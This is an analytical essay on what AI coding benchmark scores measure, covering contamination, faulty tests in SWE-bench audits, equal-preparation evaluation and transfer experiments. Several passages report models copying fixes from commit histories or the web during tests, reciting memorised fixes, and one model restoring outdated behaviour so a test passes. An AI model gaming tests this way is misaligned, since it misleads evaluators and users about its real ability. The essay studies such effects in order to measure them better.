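In November 2026, the economist Robin Hanson asked on his blog Overcoming Bias how many dimensions intelligence has. If it has only a few, an AI that becomes extremely good in a few areas should learn most other tasks much more easily, but if it has many, developers will have to put a lot of work into each of a great many areas.

Hanson compares AI companies to a country that trains its students only in math. Giving the best students the most important jobs might go fairly well, because people who learn math easily tend to learn other hard tasks easily too. But the country wouldn't get rich by selling math consulting to the world, because demand is too low and being good at math doesn't make people productive enough in other professions.

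A high coding score might identify models that are also good at other work, just as a math grade identifies good learners, without showing that training on code made them good at that work. Even the link between coding scores and other abilities is doubtful if some models have been trained on coding far more than others, since a math grade is a poor guide to talent when some students have had years of extra tutoring.

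Hanson bets that some people are smarter mostly because they have better brain hardware, not because they have a few general tricks for learning. In his view, people inherit much the same large set of methods for particular tasks, and smarter people use them faster and more reliably. A model trained on math and code would have the methods for those fields but lack most of the others. Hanson concludes that even if AI rapidly improved itself at math and coding, it would take decades to spread through the world economy.

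People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but this doesn't refute him. Astral Codex Ten gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and this could arise because some people's brains work better overall.

A stronger objection is that models also have something like hardware, namely their size, design and learning method. An AI that was superb at math and code might find a better learning method, which would help in every field. Hanson's forecast of decades is reasonable only if such discoveries are unlikely or slow to take effect.

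Even without any transfer, coding skill could lead to better performance in other fields by making training in them cheaper. ChinaTalk notes that a developer may eventually prefer to have a model such as GPT-6 Astra create training environments for making slides rather than buy them from a vendor. Quality may be an obstacle. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because their makers used AI to copy websites and the copies were buggy.

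Hanson also cites economic evidence. He says AI has gained little traction in most jobs outside coding and that AI companies' revenue has plateaued. He adds that software engineers' total pay hasn't noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI had made engineers much more productive.

This evidence is weak. Hanson gives no figures for the plateau, and his prediction about pay depends on demand for software growing enough to absorb the extra output. One commenter replied that the benefits of coding agents had been obvious to many engineers for only about a year, so companies hadn't yet completed an annual round of reviews and hiring. Another argued that organizations are slow to adopt AI's work because colleagues have to understand and trust new code before they accept it. If they are right, slow change in other jobs is poor evidence of whether coding ability transfers.

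### What the two views predict

The table compares the predictions of the two views with those of the general-ability view.

| | Drilling | Domain by domain | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming work unlike the benchmarks | Much worse than the scores suggest | Good | Good |
| Other fields in which developers trained the model | Good test scores, weaker real work | Good | Good |
| Fields in which developers did not train it | Poor | Little improvement | Improvement alongside coding |
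| Effect of training only on code | Better at similar coding tasks | Better at programming, little change elsewhere | Better in unrelated fields too |

The best way to distinguish the drilling view from the domain-by-domain view is to test models on unfamiliar software projects. If they do about as well as their benchmark scores suggest, the drilling view is wrong, but the domain-by-domain view could still be right.

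Fields a model was not trained on are the best place to test the general-ability view, but outsiders can rarely identify them. Burnham would like to see whether scores on an unusual benchmark rise with general capability. He notes that people outside the companies don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.

The domain-by-domain view also implies that models should improve in a field after developers start buying or building tasks for it, and that progress there should slow if developers stop. If general ability drives the gains, models that get better at everything else should also keep improving in a field that developers neglect.

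## How much of a coding score belongs to the benchmark itself

A coding score can rise without a matching rise in programming ability in three main ways. The SWE-bench task of repairing SymPy's function `kernS` can illustrate each of them:

- **Contamination.** The model might repair `kernS` by recalling the SymPy developers' fix from its training data.
- **Faulty tests.** The tests demand something the task doesn't mention. They might accept only a repair that adds a helper function with a particular name, and a model could then pass only by guessing or remembering the name.
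- **Training on the test task.** The model has never seen this bug, but it has repaired thousands of others presented in the same form and knows what sort of patch passes.

Contamination and faulty tests are clearly measurement errors. Training on the test task is harder to judge, because models can gain real skill from practice as well as familiarity with the test.

### Contamination

When a benchmark is built from public code, its answers are available to train on from the start. The fix for each SWE-bench task is part of a public project, and later versions usually contain the repaired code. A model can therefore learn the answer by training on the project, even if the developer removes every copy of the benchmark from the training data.

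Developers check for contamination by comparing their training data with the benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. The researchers looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But a check on new training tasks can't show whether the underlying model had already seen benchmark items in pre-training.

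Searching training data for text that matches a benchmark can miss paraphrased test items, according to the review of earlier work in *BAITBENCH* (2026). Training data derived from a benchmark can also contaminate a model without containing an exact copy of any item. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data. They add that nobody else has access to the training data, so outsiders can't run even a simple text search.

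An older result suggests that the effect can be large. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites 2024 work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Models did better on the problems most similar to their pre-training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Problems that appear often on the web may also be easier, which could explain part of the gap.

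### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best evidence on SWE-bench Verified comes from OpenAI, which created it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

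OpenAI examined the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that a correct fix didn't need. OpenAI called these tests narrow.
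- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't request. OpenAI called these tests wide.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests belongs to a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix introduced a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes the tests before they check anything.

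An example of a wide test comes from SymPy, whose developers fixed three separate problems in one function in a single pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, and OpenAI found that models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Faults like these lower the score of a model that simply does what the task says, and help only a model that somehow has information about the hidden requirement. For example, one task from Django, a Python framework for building websites, requires a new parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on the task included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

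The 59.4% applies to 138 tasks that o3 often failed, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0% in Vals AI's tests, which means it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

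Claude Opus 5 may have memorized the hidden requirements, or it may have learned enough about the conventions of these projects to guess them, as an experienced contributor sometimes could. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. Whichever explanations apply, the top 13 points of that score are poor evidence of skill at solving the problems as written.

OpenAI also tested for contamination directly. It had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 knew the official fix and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. A second AI model rated how much each answer revealed, and another check was meant to catch cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes:

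- GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition that a Django fix had added, after seeing a fragment of the task description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment in the code that the fix had deleted.
- Gemini 3 Flash Preview needed only a task's ID to recite the new rule for valid usernames in Django.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how many tasks the models remembered or how many points this added. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but doesn't say how much more likely. A model could also remember a fix it would have found anyway.

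OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for wanting to retire the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source models. But OpenAI's examples of faulty tests are public, so anyone can check them, and its examples of contamination include its own model.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

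OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released as a harder successor. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less than in its predecessor, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

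The recommendation lasted five months. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 the company published a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time it screened the whole public set:

1. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks that might be faulty.
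2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a truly missing requirement from one that a programmer could work out. A researcher then made the final judgment and counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set.
3. Separately, five trained software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis, and they counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

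OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews agreed fairly well, although the engineers were stricter. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so any faults the filter missed would add to the total.

An outside audit of the whole set gave a somewhat lower figure. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. That count leaves out tasks whose tests are too easy to pass, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two audits task by task because, as Ganhotra complains, the company didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

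A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks partly because some of the faults make tasks easier. In about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. They thought about 180 other tasks were broken for different reasons. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 36 of those 180. Some of the 180 that it passed may have been fair tasks that a model could solve by studying nearby code. In others, the model probably knew or found information that the task didn't include.

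Models sometimes found the answer during the test. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Cursor tested how much this mattered, according to Hyrax (2026), a company blog. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

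The score fell much less than the 63% figure might suggest. If the two runs are comparable, the model had looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score dropped only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Copying an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't have solved the task itself, though memory from training may have helped this model in the second run.

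Broken tasks alone can't explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, because the tasks stayed the same while the scores changed. The models must have become better at programming, at guessing what the tests required, or at remembering and finding answers. Cursor's figures suggest that finding answers during the test explains less than half of the rise. Even without access to the history or the web, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 50 points more than the best model had eight months before the peak. But Cursor didn't rule out answers the model remembered from training, and its harness may have differed from the one behind the earlier score.

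### Tests that are too easy to pass

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked at tasks that models failed, so it was unlikely to catch tests that let bad fixes through. *SWE-ABS* (2026) covers that problem. The researchers wrote stronger tests for 251 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and ran them on 11,041 patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, about one in five, and the scores of the five best agents fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points.

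All of the top 30 agents also changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth place. A buyer who chose an agent for its one- or two-point lead would have been relying partly on weak tests.

The drop of 14.56 points is a useful estimate of how much weak tests inflated these scores, provided the new tests are fair. A stronger test can require something unnecessary, as the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified did. Even a good set of tests can pass code that maintainers wouldn't merge.

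Weak tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so the errors may partly cancel out in the total. They can still distort comparisons between models, because a model that writes careless code benefits more from weak tests, and a model that has memorized the official fix loses less from strict ones.

### Whether practice on SWE-bench helps with other coding

Even if all contamination were removed and all the tests repaired, a model that has practiced on SWE-bench tasks might be better only at SWE-bench, and not at programming in general. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tests whether this is the case. It comes from JetBrains Research, which is part of a company that makes programming tools.

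The researchers built new tasks from Django, which supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified. If training on SWE-bench makes a model better at working on real projects, they reasoned, it should help with other tasks in the same code. They used three kinds:

- **Method generation.** The model writes the body of a method (a function that belongs to a class of objects) from its name, inputs and description.
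- **Method completion.** The model finishes a partly written method.
- **Program repair.** The model restores a damaged method, using the error message from a failing test.

The suite had 3,180 training examples and 359 test tasks. A model got one attempt at each, and the attempt passed only if Django's own tests passed. The team also used 341 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained problems from programming contests.

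The first models tested were general ones that nobody had tuned specially for SWE-bench, and even their rankings changed between tasks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct did better than the company's Qwen3-32B at completing Django methods but worse on SWE-bench.

The second group was publicly available checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that other teams had trained for SWE-bench. They scored much higher on SWE-bench than the models they came from. But they got worse more often than better on the three kinds of Django task and LiveCodeBench. None improved on all four, and only one, DeepSWE-Preview, had more gains than losses.

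*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* reports an experiment in which models were trained on one kind of Django task at a time. Each model improved significantly on the kind it was trained on, but the effects on the other kinds and on LiveCodeBench were weak or negative. The abstract concludes that a few benchmarks aren't enough to evaluate models when developers are under pressure to optimize for them.

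The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on SWE-bench but little or not at all on other coding tasks, even in the same project. A higher score alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has become a better programmer.

This is much weaker evidence about frontier models. The two general models above have 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), presumably far fewer than the leading models. A small model trained on a narrow set of tasks is more likely to lose some of its other skills. Frontier developers train on many kinds of tasks at once, partly to prevent this, and their models have improved on newly released coding benchmarks too.

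The Django tasks may also have failed to measure what the checkpoints learned. SWE-bench rewards a model for searching a large codebase, running code and correcting its mistakes over many steps. Each Django task specified the method to write and allowed a single attempt, so an agent that had become much better at finding bugs would have had little chance to show it. Still, a model that had become a better programmer in general shouldn't have become worse at filling in methods, so the losses count against the broadest claims.

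### Giving every model the same preparation

One way to separate preparation from ability is to prepare every model equally before the test. In an imaginary example, models A and B take a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. A scores 60% and B scores 45%. An evaluator then fine-tunes both on the same set of similar tasks, none of them from the benchmark, and tests them again.

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
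| Before equal training | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| After equal training | 63% | 61% | 2 points |
| Gain | 3 points | 16 points | |

Giving the models equal preparation removes 13 of the 15 points between them. The remaining 2 points could be luck, since the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points with 500 tasks. The original 15-point gap is very hard to explain by chance.

The likely explanation is that A had already received most of this training and B had not. The result shows that a modest amount of practice can supply most of A's original lead. A is therefore not worth much extra money to someone who plans to fine-tune a model for her own work.

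Before the extra training, A really could solve more of the tasks than B, so its 60% was not fake. A customer who wants to use a model as it comes should still prefer A. A may also have learned more than tricks from practice. B might have gained 16 points by learning what the graders want, or it might have learned to read code better, in which case both models now have a real skill that only A had before.

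The two scores also don't measure performance on work outside programming. To find out what a model learned from the practice, we would have to test both models on tasks that differ from the practice material in form as well as content.

### Results from Moritz Hardt's group

The method comes from Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models, meaning models before any post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The models date from 2024 or earlier and none was close to today's frontier, but the experiments are still the clearest demonstration of the effect.

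They used two benchmarks that were popular at the time: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school math problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because around then developers had begun to report practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training. To compare models fairly, they fitted this equation to the scores:

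A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy and C is the computing power used to pre-train it. Below a threshold c, accuracy stays at r, the score expected from random guessing. Above it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of C at a rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power. ε is random noise.

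Before any adjustment, θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks.

They also recreated the gap on purpose by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which gained an advantage much like that of the newer ones. The advantage disappeared after all of the models were trained further.

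A third experiment separated contamination from familiarity with a type of question. On two other question sets, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the evaluators scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned it. When the evaluators presented the same questions as a multiple-choice test, the newer models pulled ahead. Models that had memorized the answers should have led in both formats, so the newer models' advantage came mostly from familiarity with multiple-choice questions rather than deeper knowledge.

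The math result is harder to interpret because the older models may have learned some math from the six hundred thousand practice problems. If so, the equal scores afterwards would mean that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had taught the older models a skill, and not just helped them use one they already had on an unfamiliar format.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used a method that can teach the models less. They gave each model a single labeled example to learn the format. The model then practiced on the benchmark's questions without seeing the correct answers, earning a reward when its answer matched the one it gave most often. To check that models weren't just adapting to particular questions, the researchers trained them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same.

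One study compared the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained further to reason. The published scores of these versions averaged 27 points higher than the original model's. After all the models received equal preparation, the gap almost vanished. This suggests that most of the published gains came from bringing out an ability the model already had.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned by imitating a much stronger model, was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Post-training can therefore give a model an advantage that remains when other models get the same preparation, at least when the model has a strong teacher.

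Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in the fine-tuning method. When they fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples before a math test, its accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on where the examples came from. For models A and B, different practice tasks might have left a gap of 8 points instead of 2.

### Rankings after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later tested the method on a wider range of tasks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The benchmarks covered language, common sense, science, math and medicine, but not coding.

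Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. Without fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.52, which corresponds to agreement on about 76% of model pairs. Fine-tuning raised the average to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

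After fine-tuning, a single dimension accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This gives some support to the view that models differ mainly in one general ability and that unequal preparation hides it. It also means that even if this ability exists, a raw score can be a poor guide to it. For coding, both points are still conjecture. The dimension might reflect little more than how much computing power went into each model. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice, where the format is easier to separate from the underlying skill than it is in repairing a large program.

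Equal preparation might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from ICML 2026, treats benchmarking as a game in which a benchmark's designer sets the rules and developers then decide how much effort to put into raising their scores. Under today's rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing its own plan alone. If the designer tunes every model equally before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their underlying quality.

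Hardt doesn't want to ban training on the test task. In 2024, he and his coauthors compared it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers never prohibited altitude training, and athletes everywhere then adopted it. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults.

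His remedy is difficult to apply to the best coding models. An evaluator would need permission to fine-tune each company's model, and enough practice tasks to make up for differences in the tasks the companies had already trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warned that training on private task data could be hard to correct for. Companies that pay for private coding tasks are unlikely to share them, and training every model on a few thousand public tasks might leave most of those companies' advantage intact.

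## Whether training on code improves other abilities

The most direct way to test whether coding ability carries over is to train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. Researchers compare the same model before and after the training, so a gain can't come from differences in size or pre-training data, which can explain gaps between two companies' models. Training on code alone should raise scores in unrelated fields if coding strength reflects general ability, but should change little outside programming if models improve one domain at a time.

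### More code in pre-training

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, varied the code that a model reads in pre-training. They continued the pre-training of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words). General text made up 70% of the mix, and material related to code repositories made up the rest. The researchers changed only 12% of the mix, which they filled in three ways:

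- **Raw code** from about 300,000 GitHub repositories.
- **Reconstructed histories** of how someone might have written those repositories. A language model looked at each finished repository and wrote a plan, an order for creating the files and the reasoning behind each one. The researchers then replaced the code it had written with the real code.
- **Refined histories**, in which the researchers kept a rewritten piece of reasoning only if it made the real code easier to predict.

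The constructed histories are meant to supply the planning and debugging that a finished repository leaves out. If training on code teaches a model to plan, it should do so best when the training data includes the plans.

| Test | Existing mix | Raw code | Refined histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 16.5% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 59.7% | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 66.7% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
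| AGIEval (exam questions) | 36.9% | 35.8% | 36.9% |

The coding score more than doubled, while scores on the two broad reasoning tests moved by about a point at most. Zeng and colleagues still describe the result as positive transfer to general reasoning. They point to a harder math test, where the score rose from 1.6% to 3.8%, but the model still failed 96% of the problems, so it had not learned much math.

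The planning results were also mixed. On a set of research tasks, training on the refined histories instead of raw code raised one planning score from 47.1 to 47.8 but lowered another from 16.1 to 10.4. A general improvement in planning should have raised both.

This experiment compares kinds of code, since every version of the mix contained repository material and Llama-3-8B had already been trained on a lot of code. A model with no previous training on code might gain more from its first billion tokens of code than Llama-3-8B gained from better code.

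### From coding tasks to other coding tasks

The Surge AI experiment described earlier tested whether training on some coding tasks improves performance on others. Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or zero if the model broke existing behavior.

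| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.089 |

Several of the gains are uncertain on their own. On SWE-Marathon, for example, the model went from solving one task to solving five. But the model improved on all five benchmarks, and together the gains give a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the training had no effect. Surge AI collected its training tasks before three of the benchmarks came out, so it can't have modeled the tasks on them. The result also holds for those three (p = 0.004).

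The gains were evidence against the view that developers have only given their models narrow training. DeepSWE's tasks require larger features than the training tasks did, and SWE-Marathon has projects far longer than anything in training. Two of the benchmarks also used a harness that the model hadn't trained in. The model improved least on SWE-Bench Pro, whose format is closest to the training tasks, although its many broken tasks may have left less room to improve.

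Mehta and colleagues also found that before training, most of the model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built almost everything correctly but wrote two functions in the wrong place, so it passed only 121 of 137 tests and failed the task. After training, it put the functions in the requested place and passed every test.

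Another task called for a program to solve a two-dimensional physics problem, with no reference answer. The untrained model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional and checked its program against data based on the same assumption. The trained model picked a two-dimensional solution, worked backward to the input that would produce it, and checked whether its program recovered the solution. This exposed an error that it could fix before submitting.

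Reading every requirement and checking work independently would be just as useful to an accountant. However, the researchers took their examples from tasks that the model newly solved, so they were likely to find better habits. All six of their benchmarks were coding benchmarks with a written request and an automatic check, so we don't know whether the trained model would read a contract more carefully.

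These results look better than those of the Django study, in which smaller models trained for SWE-bench often got worse at related coding tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code is about thirty times larger than the models in that study whose size is known. Mehta and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, which limits how much a model can forget. They did only one training run. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits if buyers believe that a few expert tasks can improve a model substantially.

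### From office work to code

In an earlier experiment at Surge AI, described in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and files. None of the tasks was about software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns and used several programs.

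The model's scores rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Its scores on three external tests of tool use also rose, by 3.5 to 9.6 points.

The researchers trained the model once and ran no significance tests. By a rough calculation, a gain of 5.8 points on 731 tasks is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in which tasks the model solved. A second training run might still have given a different result. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is two or three tasks out of 89 and could easily be due to chance.

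The model's behavior changed in similar ways in both kinds of work. In a scheduling task, the untrained model stated that it could choose only courses at a certain level, then broke that rule while fixing a problem with the number of credits. In a software task, an outdated test required the behavior the model was supposed to change, so the model restored that behavior to make the test pass. Both times, it failed to meet the main goal while fixing a smaller problem. The trained model identified the software test as outdated. It also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%.

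If training on a few hundred office tasks can add almost six points to a coding score, part of that score must depend on something those tasks also train. This is some of the best evidence that coding scores partly measure an ability shared with other work, though it is less clear what that ability is.

Some of the office tasks used a terminal and bash, a language for giving a computer commands, and both coding benchmarks require these too.

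Before the reinforcement learning, the model also learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It may have picked up that model's general way of working, which it might have learned from examples in another field too. The researchers didn't test the two stages separately.

The reward may have taught persistence as well. If an attempt met fewer than half of the criteria, the model could still get credit for effort:

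e = min(0.30, 0.05 × min(tool calls, 6)) + 0.05 if it finished normally + 0.05 if it used more than three different tools

The model's reward was the larger of its effort score and the share of criteria it had met. An attempt that met no criteria could therefore earn 0.40 for making six tool calls with four different tools and finishing normally. A model that often gives up will do better on almost any long task once it learns to keep going. The researchers acknowledge this and say they didn't run a version without the effort reward. But the model got no direct reward for writing tests or keeping to the original goal, so the effort reward doesn't easily explain those changes.

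The experiment also tests transfer from office tasks to code, whereas the main dispute is about whether coding practice helps with other work. Transfer may be easier in the direction tested, because software projects often come with tests that a model can run, while in office tasks it usually has to work out for itself what to check. Someone who has learned to check work without tests can easily use them when they exist, but a person who has always relied on tests may not know how to check work without them.

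### From code to math and puzzles

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained models on code alone and tested them on other kinds of tasks. They used two versions of Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and an instruct version already trained to follow instructions. They trained both with reinforcement learning on about 12,000 programming problems.

| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
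|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (math problems) | 56.4% | 50.8% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 (math contest) | 10.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| CountDown (arithmetic puzzles) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 22.6% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 17.9% | 13.9% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 0.3% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 32.1% |

The instruct model improved on four of the five tests, as the general-ability view predicts, but only the gain on Knights and Knaves is substantial. The gain on AIME is a single problem out of 30, and the three-point gain on MATH500 is about one standard error.

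The base model got worse on everything except Zebra. Li and colleagues looked at its answers and concluded that the rigid format of the coding data had carried over to other questions. The model often gave its answers in a form the grader couldn't parse.

Format, rather than transfer, may also explain the base model's rise on Zebra from 0.3% to 31.2%. The instruct model started very close to 31.2% and barely improved with the same training. The base model could probably solve many of these puzzles already but hadn't been answering in the required form.

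So a small model's score can rise or fall a lot because of the way it writes its answers. This makes experiments that start from base models hard to interpret, and frontier developers don't release base models in that state anyway. The results from instruct models are more relevant and suggest a modest benefit to closely related kinds of reasoning. Math and logic puzzles have exact answers that a program can check, much as it can check code, so even a clear gain on them would be little evidence of improvement in management or law.

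### From math and conversation to code

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts at a time. One version practiced math problems, and a program checked its final answers. Another practiced open-ended conversation, and a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored its replies. The researchers also trained two versions by imitation, one on worked math solutions and one on conversations.

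| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 44.1% | 4.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on math | 79.8% | 82.9% | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on conversation | 79.2% | 82.3% | 56.4% | 61.2% |
| Imitation of math solutions | 65.8% | 62.2% | 49.6% | 5.2% |
| Imitation of conversations | 46.2% | 64.6% | 51.9% | 2.6% |

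Training on math problems raised a model's HumanEval score by 24 points, although almost none of the problems involved programming. Training on just a thousand conversation prompts raised the score nearly as much, to 83.5%.

The model can't have learned Python from conversations that weren't about Python, so it must have known enough already, and the training helped it use what it knew. Results from a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, support this. It scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training, far below the smaller model's 58.5%, and between 84.8% and 90.2% afterward, depending on the training. The larger model is unlikely to have known less about programming than the smaller one to begin with.

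Yin and colleagues argue that their models' reasoning improved. They sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that the share of problems with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer was rare throughout. This is good evidence of better reasoning in math, but they give no such analysis for HumanEval, where the gains were much larger and may have a different explanation.

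These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that math training usually hurt coding. In their most extreme case, training on CountDown puzzles cut a base model's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%. Training the same base model on ordinary math problems raised its HumanEval score to 82.0% but lowered its MBPP score from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests ask for short Python programs, so differences in prompts and formats are a more likely cause of these opposite results than changes in programming ability.

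Transfer to conversation was more limited. Training on math raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but training on conversation raised it to twice that. General-Reasoner-4B scored only 30.3%, although other researchers had trained it on about 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers. A language model judged these conversations, and a second judge gave lower scores but ranked the models in much the same order.

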